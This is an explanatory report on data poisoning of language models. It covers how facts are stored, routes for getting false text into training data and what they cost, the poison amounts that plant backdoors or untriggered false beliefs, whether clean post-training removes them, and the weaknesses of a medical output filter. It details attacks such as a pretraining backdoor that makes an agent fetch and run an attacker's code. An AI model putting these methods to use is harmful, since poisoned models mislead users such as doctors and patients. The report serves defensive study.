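# Output filters and training-time defences against the poisoning of a language model's knowledge

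## What a model knows, how it can be corrupted, and where defences can sit

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, again and again, which word or piece of a word (a token) should come next. Developers build one by running an enormous quantity of writing through it, mostly web pages, and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Along the way the model picks up facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It picks up falsehoods the same way, and nothing in the basic procedure tells the two apart. So a person who can get false text into the training data can sometimes get a false belief into the model. Deliberately doing this, or planting other harmful content there, is data poisoning. ("Know" and "believe" are the field's shorthand for what a model has stored and how that shapes its output. Nothing below depends on whether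 a model has a mind.)

There are two broad kinds of defence against poisoning. An output filter is a check outside the model that passes, blocks or flags each answer the model generates. A training-time defence is any measure on the training data or training method meant to stop the model learning the false content. People disagree about whether an output filter is enough, and it is unclear how far anyone can verify that a finished model's knowledge is sound.

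### How facts get into the weights

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and large models have billions of them. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first and longest stage, which uses mostly web text. A shorter stage, post-training, then turns the result into an assistant or agent. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data.

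Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, uses a simplified case to show how a model stores and recalls a fact. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays", the model should continue with "basketball", a word that appears nowhere in the input. The model keeps a list of numbers for each word, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. Certain patterns in the numbers stand for properties, and Beckmann compares them to sliders. First, a component called an attention head copies the "Michael" property to the position of "Jordan". Then one grid of weights in the multi-layer perceptron, the other main component, responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" occurring together and pushes up a "Michael Jordan" slider. A second grid links that slider to others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", and pushes those up too. Another attention head carries the result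 to the end of the phrase, where the model makes its prediction.

On this account, the fact is the link. It is stored in the weights whether or not anyone is asking about Jordan, and in the simplest version it could be a single number. Beckmann adds that such links are whatever the model formed in training, and that they "can be wrong".

In real models, a single neuron usually helps represent many concepts, and a model can learn more features than it has neurons, a condition known as superposition (*Putting a Face to Forgetting*, 2026). Researchers also disagree about where models store facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports networks that stored facts in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to each subject before any processing, while the perceptron served as a general-purpose selector. In one experiment, the researchers replaced every fact with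 a random new one, wrote the new facts into the embeddings and left the perceptron frozen. The perceptron still selected the right answers with substantial accuracy.

How a model turns sentences into links is better understood from its behaviour than from its internals. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that a made-up substance cures a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded plain sentences. The models learned to answer questions about the facts even though they had seen no such questions in training, and they could confirm a fact before they could produce it unaided. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model through pretraining and found that it kept both learning and forgetting facts, so the finished weights reflect only what the model knew when training stopped.

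### Why nobody can read off a list

An engineer who opens a model's files therefore finds billions of numbers and no entry for Michael Jordan. Researchers usually test what a model knows with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers are known in advance, but *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) points out that benchmarks reveal only knowledge that somebody thought to ask about.

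Their own method starts from one subject, say San Francisco, and prompts the model for all the facts it has on that subject as triplets of subject, relation and object. Each new thing named in the answers then becomes a subject, and the process repeats. The result is a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triplets. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, extracted 100 million triplets from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this way for $14,000.

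This is the closest thing to an inventory that exists, but it falls well short of one. Giordano and colleagues call the result a "lower bound" because the wording of the prompts affects which facts the model produces. The language of the prompts matters too. Gemma 4 26B gave about 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English. The lists also contain errors that aren't marked. One model's list put the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid, a San Francisco skyscraper, near its base instead of at the top, and noticing the mistake required knowing the building.

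### Two meanings of "knowledge base"

"Knowledge base" can mean either stored knowledge, which a model learns in training and holds in its weights, or a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents that a model searches while answering. This report is about stored knowledge.

A retrieval store is much easier to correct. Lewis and colleagues (2020) joined a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and showed, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, that replacing the index could update what the system knew. An operator can delete a false page from such a store, and the next search will no longer find it. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database because operators can adjust it without retraining the model.

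Retrieval stores can also be attacked, although defenders at least have a document to find and remove. NIST describes attacks that plant documents in these stores, and treats them separately from the poisoning of training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text are often the more pressing danger for deployed tools that search or act.

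Moving knowledge into a model's weights gives up what *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) calls "direct writability", so developers have to retrain or rebuild something to revise a fact. Retraining can also leave the old fact partly in place. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned a fact, changed the answer in every training sentence and trained them further. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to confirm the old answer or the new one, they confirmed both. The researchers point out that the new sentences, like most real corrections, never said the old answer was false. Updating one fact can also affect others. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that some correct answers about connected facts turned wrong after an update, as far as five links away.

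### What poisoning can do to a model

NIST defines a data poisoning attacker as someone who controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The attack can happen during pretraining or post-training. Its results fall into three groups, and a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so typical evaluations can fail to detect the backdoor, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that as few as 250 documents can plant a backdoor.

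Poisoning can also lower a model's overall quality. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who flips the labels on training examples.

An untriggered false belief is a falsehood learned in training that can affect answers without any special cue. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, observe that most poisoning studies add a trigger, so researchers have studied this case less. NIST's nearest category, targeted poisoning, covers altered behaviour on particular queries, but its example for language models involves a trigger word.

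The untriggered false belief matters most for the dispute over output filters. Once the model has learned it, anyone who asks about the subject, or for something that depends on it, may get the error without further action by the attacker. A backdoor works only when someone supplies the trigger, and NIST remarks that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. General loss of quality tends to show up on ordinary tests, because the model has become worse at everything.

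A model that has learned falsehoods can still do well on general tests. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and a matched copy on true ones, then gave both a broad exam of 14,042 questions. The copy with the false capitals scored 0.31 percentage points lower, a gap that chance could easily explain. Both copies scored about four points below the original model, so the extra training did some harm itself, but the falsehoods added almost none that the exam could detect. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, which altered 1.1% of a model's weights to insert incorrect biomedical facts and checked the method on 1,025 such facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Because that experiment edited the weights directly, it shows that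 a model can hold false facts and still perform well on other tasks, but not how easily poisoned data would produce such a model.

### One error and four places to stop it

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a medical assistant built on a language model. Drug A, a blood thinner, and drug B, a painkiller, can cause severe internal bleeding when taken together. Before the model was trained, someone published web pages stating that the combination is safe, and the model learned this claim. One doctor asks whether a patient on drug A can take drug B, and the assistant answers yes. Another doctor asks for a discharge plan for a patient who takes drug A and has back pain. The assistant includes drug B in the plan and doesn't mention safety.

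The developer's first chance to stop this was to exclude the pages during data collection, either by comparing their statements with a trusted reference or by accepting only text with good provenance (a record of where data came from and what was done to it). Either way, the developer would have had to pick out a handful of pages from hundreds of millions.

The next chance to defend the model came during training. Li and colleagues describe methods that pick out the more reliable samples as training goes on, or that reduce the effect of poisoned ones. Such a method might have limited the false pages' effect on the weights even if the pages were in the data.

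Before release, testers could have examined the finished model. The simplest method is a direct question test, in which testers ask about the fact and score the answer without looking inside the model. Another is an internal probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to detect a property, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. It is difficult to test every fact that might have been corrupted. A list of 2,000 drugs contains 1,999,000 pairs. A large developer could afford to ask two million short questions, but one question per pair would not cover doses, combinations of three drugs or the many ways to word each question.

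The last place to catch poisoned knowledge is the answer itself. A filter could extract the claim "drug A is safe with drug B", look the pair up in a database of drug interactions and block the reply if the database contradicts it. That would deal with the first doctor's question. The discharge plan makes no such claim, so a filter would have to detect two drug names on one list and check them as a pair. A well-designed filter might do that if its designers had foreseen the need.

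### The claim under test

The claim that output filtering is not enough has a weak form and a strong form, and people confuse the two. The weak form is that output filters miss some errors caused by corrupted knowledge. A single missed error would prove this, and probably no engineer would deny it.

The strong form is that only protecting the knowledge itself gives adequate safety. For this to be true, the errors that slip past even a good filter must be too many or too serious for the use in question, and protecting the knowledge must do better. A filter that caught 99 bad answers in 100 would satisfy the weak form and might still be adequate for a trivia app, though perhaps not for prescribing. Neither approach may reach the standard a hospital needs, in which case the strong form would be false even though filters were inadequate.

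Others argue that screening answers is the practical choice because nobody can clean data on the scale of the web, and there is decent evidence for that premise. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined text from tools that feed junk to AI companies' web crawlers. In a reproduction of one well-known set of filters for code, 93.6% of one tool's output got through, although an audit found defects in 66.5% of the samples it checked. The paper also searched more than 443 million documents of FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset, for pages from another tool. It found one page of machine-made gibberish, which the dataset's language filter had scored as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page is a very low rate, but these filters look at surface quality, and a well-written lie about two drugs has no surface defects for them to detect.

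Two medical papers recommend screening a model's outputs. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the effects of poisoning a tiny share of training tokens and proposes checking answers against a knowledge graph. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends evaluating outputs against biomedical knowledge bases, as one layer among several. NIST is more cautious about detectors that use a language model to judge outputs. In discussing malicious prompts, it says these detectors may provide "supplementary assurance", but warns that they may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

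The size of a pretraining dataset does not always make cleaning it impractical. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline that removed documents related to biological threats from a pretraining dataset, with a machine-learning filter that used an estimated 0.83% of the computation spent on training the model. That was easier than removing false medical claims, though, because the pipeline could discard everything on its subject, true or false. A medical assistant needs the pages about drugs A and B, so whoever cleans its data has to work out which pages are right.

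## How false content enters training data and survives later training

The false pages about drugs A and B affect the final model only if a crawler collects them, the developer's filters let them through, the model learns the claim, and the claim survives post-training. Researchers have measured each of these steps, but usually one at a time, and often with poisoned data much cruder than a plausible sentence about two drugs.

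### From a web page to a dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could do so. They started with large image datasets, many of which are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images afresh. If a site's owner has stopped paying for the domain name, whoever buys it controls what those users download. The researchers found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they examined. They bought a few lapsed domains per dataset, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they swapped 1,000 images in a training set of about 400 million, which made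 the model mislabel the target image 60% of the time.

Developers who train on Wikipedia usually use the snapshots it publishes twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism fairly quickly, but a snapshot keeps any false edit that is live when the article is copied, and the researchers found that this timing was predictable. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they checked. They made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

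Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already exploited lapsed domains, and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, which lets a downloader reject a file that has changed. This check also rejects images that websites have resized or re-encoded for harmless reasons. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals.

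Wikipedia's share of the training data also varies a great deal. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, considered a dataset in which Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data, and calculated that tampering with the encyclopedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the whole. In Dolma 3, a more recent open dataset, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of documents. Poisoning 6.5% of those would reach only about 0.004% of the dataset's documents. (The comparison is rough, since the older share appears to count tokens.)

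An attacker who wants more reach has to use the rest of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where people can add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a poisoned comment ends up in a training dataset by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

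The researchers estimated P(injectable) by scanning 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

To estimate P(captured), researchers copied web pages that had comments and replaced the comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through a tool that extracts plain text from web pages and discards menus and other clutter. The tool kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

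For the last factor, they ran the text through the filters used to build Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. About 5.5% of the pages passed all the filters.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of documents. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3.

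The figure describes how much of the dataset an attacker could reach by trying every page in the crawl, and nobody has found that much poison in real data. It is also based on the assumption that the attacker can post on every page with comments. In the paper's breakdown by platform, fewer than a quarter of those pages accept comments from people without an account. If an attacker used only those pages, and the comments survived filtering at the same rate, the figure would fall to about 0.03%. Spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved page would lower it further. Graf and colleagues tested one set of filters and posted comments only on their own test sites.

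The poison itself had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of the poisoned copies, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Filters of this kind score a whole document, so whether a short comment passes depends mostly on the article above it. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every check. The researchers also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival barely improved, which would make sense if the scores depended mostly on the rest of the page.

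Online advertising is one route that doesn't work, although an attacker could pay to put text on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three quarters of the slots held an advertisement inside a sealed frame that the text extractor couldn't read, and the few slots with readable text contained nothing an advertiser had written.

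Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. In Graf and colleagues' test, random characters survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, and one backdoor's trigger survived in 6.7%. False or biased claims in ordinary English survived in 65.3%, because a rewriting model is supposed to preserve a page's meaning, including any false claims. Rewriting therefore works best against the poison that is easiest to spot anyway, and offers much less protection against a false belief that needs no trigger.

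### How much poison an attack needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* challenges the view that poisoning large models is impractical. Attacks looked impractical because researchers had for years described poison as a percentage of the training data. The paper uses 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of training data. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

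The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

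Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They usually poisoned 0.1% of tokens, but they also tested lower rates with a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. This backdoor clearly worked when at least 0.001% of tokens (about a million) were poisoned, but not at 0.0001% (about 100,000). In the other experiment, the 250 documents that worked contained about 420,000 tokens, and the 100 that failed contained about 168,000. The two studies therefore agree fairly well when the amount of poison is measured in tokens.

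Graf and colleagues combine the 250-document result with their own estimate that 0.13% of attempts succeed. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset, which is feasible with automated posting. But the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and a 37-word comment has perhaps 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need thousands of comments in the dataset and several million attempts.

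There is a bigger problem with applying the number to false facts. A backdoor's trigger normally appears nowhere in the clean data, so more clean data does nothing to contradict it. A false belief has competition. Someone who wants a model to think that Paris is in Spain has to outweigh every page that puts it in France, and those pages multiply as the dataset grows. A rare drug combination might have only a few accurate pages against it. It seems likely, then, that the number of documents needed depends on how much correct text covers the subject, but the 250-document experiment didn't test this. (The next section describes an experiment with false medical claims.)

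### Whether clean training removes it

Developers choose post-training data more carefully than pretraining data, and they might hope that post-training would remove false content the model learned from the web. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often follows, and teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Two common methods are direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). For agents, developers may add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score.

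Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours in separate models, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for each, then put the models through clean fine-tuning followed by clean DPO. Three of the behaviours were still measurable at the end. The gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions also lasted, though the researchers measured this using the best of ten attempts. A backdoor meant to make the model obey harmful requests didn't work, but that wasn't due to post-training, because the models had never learned to answer such requests coherently.

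The remaining attack is closest to the drug example because it had no trigger. The researchers planted 50 preferences between products and 50 false comparisons of fact. They scored each by whether the model assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to the alternative. The model generates no answers in this test, so there are no attempts to count. After all the clean training, the poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers. One model with 7 billion parameters, asked about Texas and California, wrote that Texas was slightly smaller and gave a false area for each state to support the claim.

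In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data could survive the longer training that produces an agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with up to 0.1% of tokens poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that fetches and executes the attacker's code.

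In the 4-billion-parameter model, a backdoor with a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request survived all three stages of later training. Its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. On a single attempt, the final rate was 50.9%. The researchers justify allowing 32 attempts because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attack on a whole population of users, but the single-attempt rate is a better measure of the risk to one user in one session.

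A different trigger, made of rare characters, was much less effective, succeeding in at least one of 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts and in 1.8% of single attempts. If every prompt carried the same 1.8% risk, about 44% would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts. When the poison was reduced to 0.0005% of tokens, or 2,500 short documents, the 32-attempt success rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. That is about the same number of poisoned tokens as in the 250-document attack, which reliably produced gibberish before post-training, so the amount an attacker needs depends on the target behaviour and on the model's later training.

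The wording of the poison mattered even more. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others, written like technical notes and other ordinary documents, described the command as the correct step in that situation. After all the training, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts 3.2% of the time with the imitation conversations and 92.7% of the time with the plain statements. The researchers suggest, but haven't confirmed, that the statements gave the model a belief that nothing in the clean training corrected, while the conversations gave it a habit that ordinary chat examples easily overwrote. Still, the agent acted on something it had only read about, as the hospital assistant would if it put drug B in a discharge plan.

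Other experiments are more encouraging for developers. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used no trigger and compared the probabilities of two answers. When that text made up 0.1% of tokens, it raised the share of answers favouring the chosen company by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. Clean fine-tuning removed more of this preference from the largest model, where the increase fell to 2.6 points, than from the smallest, where it fell to 7.4.

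Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal, or about 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90%, measured as the share of prompts that got a harmful answer on a single try. Subsequent preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, cut the rate to almost zero at every model size.

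But clean preference training did not always remove the backdoor. When the researchers also poisoned the PPO data, the backdoor's success rate rose again in the larger models, even though poisoning that data alone had achieved almost nothing. Something from the earlier poison must therefore have remained in the weights. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. However, the poisoned PPO data could no longer revive the backdoor when a round of clean DPO followed the poisoned fine-tuning, which complicates their conclusion.

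### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | What the researchers planted | Model sizes | Clean training afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences and false facts, no trigger, in pretraining | 604M to 7B | Fine-tuning, DPO | Lasted, with no clear effect of size |
| Hu and colleagues | A harmful command, with a trigger, in pretraining | 0.6B to 4B | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Lasted, more strongly in larger models |
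| Graf and colleagues | A preference for a company, no trigger, in pretraining | 65M to 1.3B | Fine-tuning | Faded, and faded more in larger models |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Obedience to harmful requests, with a trigger, in fine-tuning | 1.7B to 8B | DPO or PPO | Almost zero at every size, but later poison could revive it |

The most useful comparison is between Hu and Sanderson, because both teams took their clean preference data from the same public collection of safety examples. Training on that data switched off the backdoor in Sanderson's models but made almost no difference in Hu's. One likely reason is that the examples train a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly contradicts Sanderson's backdoor but is unrelated to Hu's, which concerned a computer command. If this is right, later training removes poisoned behaviour that its examples happen to contradict, and those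 examples would rarely cover a false claim about two particular drugs. However, the experiments also differed in other ways, including the amount and timing of the poison. Sanderson's models were trained on about 90 poisoned examples late in training, while Hu's were trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens from the start.

This doesn't explain why the preferences in Graf's models faded, since safety and chat examples presumably contain little about car brands. The preferences may have faded partly because Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, which resemble the imitation conversations that did so badly for Hu. Some of the apparent fading could also come from a change in the test format. Before fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues questioned each model in the same format as its poison, but afterwards they used a standard chat format.

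Graf's and Hu's results on model size conflict partly because the sizes they tested barely overlap. Most of the decline in Graf's results happens between 65 million and 709 million parameters, while Hu's smallest model had 600 million. From 709 million to 1.3 billion, the remaining effect in Graf's results rises slightly at all three poison rates tested, although with so few test questions the rise may be noise.

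Differences in the amount of poison make the disagreement harder to explain. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data at a fixed poison rate, so their largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet it retained less of it.

Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the far larger models that companies sell, because success rose with size in everything they tested. That is a long way to extrapolate from 4 billion parameters, and results varied a lot between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, any-of-32 success ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the same attack. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of backdoors and untriggered beliefs, because they planted both in models of the same sizes and gave all the models the same post-training.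 Only the backdoor that repeated private instructions seemed to grow stronger with size. There is good evidence that some untriggered false beliefs survive post-training, but how model size affects them is not settled.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Some people are now openly trying to poison models. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data. Landymore reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and write that they "want to inflict damage" on it. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, five people are involved, some of whom work for major American AI companies.

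The organisers were encouraged by research that Anthropic published in October 2025, evidently the 250-document experiment, but it supports their plan less than they seem to think. Those 250 documents trained models to show one narrow behaviour in response to a trigger, and the models were otherwise normal. Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, which probably takes far more data. Landymore adds that nobody yet knows how many sites will join or how easily AI companies can filter the material out. The search of FineWeb described in the previous section found only one page from another such tool, which gives no sign of large-scale success.

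A Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes the group's best-known result. Members posted a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a time the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated it to people who asked whether the president was dead. The error appears to have been corrected since. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content was clearly satire.

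Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays a similar case. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked them first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the false ranking.

Despite that title, neither case shows that anyone changed a model's training. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, so a chatbot that repeats a page within a day has almost certainly found it by searching. The falsehood is then in a retrieval store, where it is easier to correct. Showing an effect on stored knowledge would require switching off the model's search access and finding that it still gave the false answer. None of these reports describes such a test.

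The two kinds of attack can still start from the same page. A post that puts false information into a search summary today may later be collected by a crawler gathering text for the next model. Its author may be a company promoting its products rather than a saboteur. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poison groups do much the same thing as companies that tailor their online text so that chatbots will mention their brands. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies have a financial interest in making chatbots recommend their products. Such a company would want a model to learn preferences like Graf's planted ones, which favour one car maker over another.

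## How a filter that checks a model's answers works

Post-training may not remove a false belief, so a hospital might prefer to check each answer as the model produces it. Alber and colleagues studied both data poisoning and this defence in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

### Poisoned medical models

The researchers used The Pile, a public training dataset that mixes medical papers with web pages, code, books and subtitles. They had a language model write false medical articles and replaced some of the training text with them. None of the articles contained a trigger. They trained six models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 31 billion tokens each, with 0.5% or 1% of tokens poisoned. To test lower poison rates, they trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens. They then had the models continue from the opening words of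 sentences about medical concepts, and read hundreds of the resulting passages to see which were harmful.

The lowest poison rate that had a significant effect was 0.001% of tokens. Tangermann quotes the details in *Poison the AI Well*: about a million tokens of vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

That is eight times as many documents as the 250 that planted a backdoor in the experiment described earlier, and about two and a half times as many tokens. This fits the idea that a false belief needs more poison because accurate text contradicts it, although the two attacks' aims differed so much that the comparison is loose. Drugs may be easier targets than common illnesses. Alber and colleagues found that names of specific medications were among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, so fewer accurate passages would contradict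 a false claim about drugs A and B.

Three common remedies failed to reduce the harmful content significantly. The researchers told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, retrieved related abstracts for it from a store of 23 million, and fine-tuned a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They caution that their models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text, so results might differ for an assistant with that training.

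### From an answer to a verdict

The filter first uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to list the answer's medical claims as triplets, such as "amoxicillin, treats, pneumonia". GPT-4 has instructions to prefer a few clear claims to many doubtful ones and to omit anything too vague, and the filter doesn't check any claim that GPT-4 leaves out.

Next, the filter looks for each triplet in BIOS, a medical knowledge graph compiled by algorithm from research papers and abstracts. The answer and the graph often use different words for the same thing, so a small language model called MedCPT converts each part of the triplet into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists, which lets the filter match "lung cancer" to the graph's entry for "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains an exact match, the filter uses only that.

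The result is a candidate triplet written entirely in the graph's terms. The claim passes if the graph contains this triplet. Otherwise, the filter treats the claim as false and flags it, even though it may be a true fact that BIOS lacks.

Negative claims need another step because the graph records almost only positive relations. The researchers noticed that a phrase like "does not treat" tended to match "may treat", so they added software that detects negation and reverses the verdict. Their example is the true claim that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke, which is caused by bleeding. The filter looks up whether aspirin may treat this kind of stroke, finds no such triplet and reverses the result, so the claim passes.

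### The two-drug answer

In the hospital example, the assistant told the first doctor that a patient on drug A could take drug B. Suppose GPT-4 records this as "drug A, does not interact with, drug B". The filter detects the negation and searches BIOS for "drug A, interacts with, drug B". If BIOS lists the interaction, the filter treats the negated claim as false and flags the answer.

If BIOS does not list the interaction, the lookup fails. The reversal then turns this failure into a pass, and the doctor gets the dangerous answer. A gap in the graph therefore causes a false alarm when a claim is positive and true, but lets an error through when a claim is negative and false. This matters because doctors are often reassured by negative claims, such as that there is no interaction, no known risk or no need to adjust the dose.

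GPT-4 might instead write "drug A, is safe with, drug B", which contains no negative word. The BIOS relations that the researchers list include "interacts with", "may treat" and "contraindication", but nothing that means "is safe with". The filter would use whichever relation had the most similar embedding. If this were "interacts with", the filter would find the real interaction in the graph and approve a claim that means the opposite. If it were "may treat", the filter would find no match and correctly flag the answer, but without detecting the false safety claim. These outcomes follow from the filter's published design, not from a test, so it is unclear how common each would be.

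In the second doctor's discharge plan, the filter would find no claim about the pair to check, a problem that a later section covers.

### What the scores mean in use

In the researchers' test, the filter had a recall of 91.9%. At that rate, 81 of every 1,000 harmful answers would get through. The filter also had an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

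Solving for precision gives 80.3%, which matches the researchers' table. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.3%, probably by mistake, because that precision would make the F1 score 86.3%.

About four in five of the filter's flags were correct (a precision of 80.3%), but precision depends on how many of the test passages were harmful. That share can be calculated from the filter's accuracy, which was 78.1%. For every harmful passage, there were on average 0.0810 misses and 0.2255 false alarms, or 0.3065 errors. The filter misjudged 21.9% of all passages, so about 71% of the passages were harmful (0.219 / 0.3065). The filter therefore flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

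Scores for three other versions of the filter, which used a different graph or embedding model, imply nearly the same harmful share. But the scores for a version labelled "manual", in which people apparently extracted the claims, imply that half the passages were harmful and that the filter flagged 22% of the harmless ones. The researchers may have tested this version on different passages. If half the passages in the main test had been harmful too, the automatic filter's false alarm rate would have been 22.5%, so the consequences of both rates are worth working out.

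Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% are harmful:

| | 56% of harmless answers flagged | 22.5% of harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 92 | 92 |
| Harmful answers missed | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless answers flagged | about 5,590 | about 2,230 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 4.0% |

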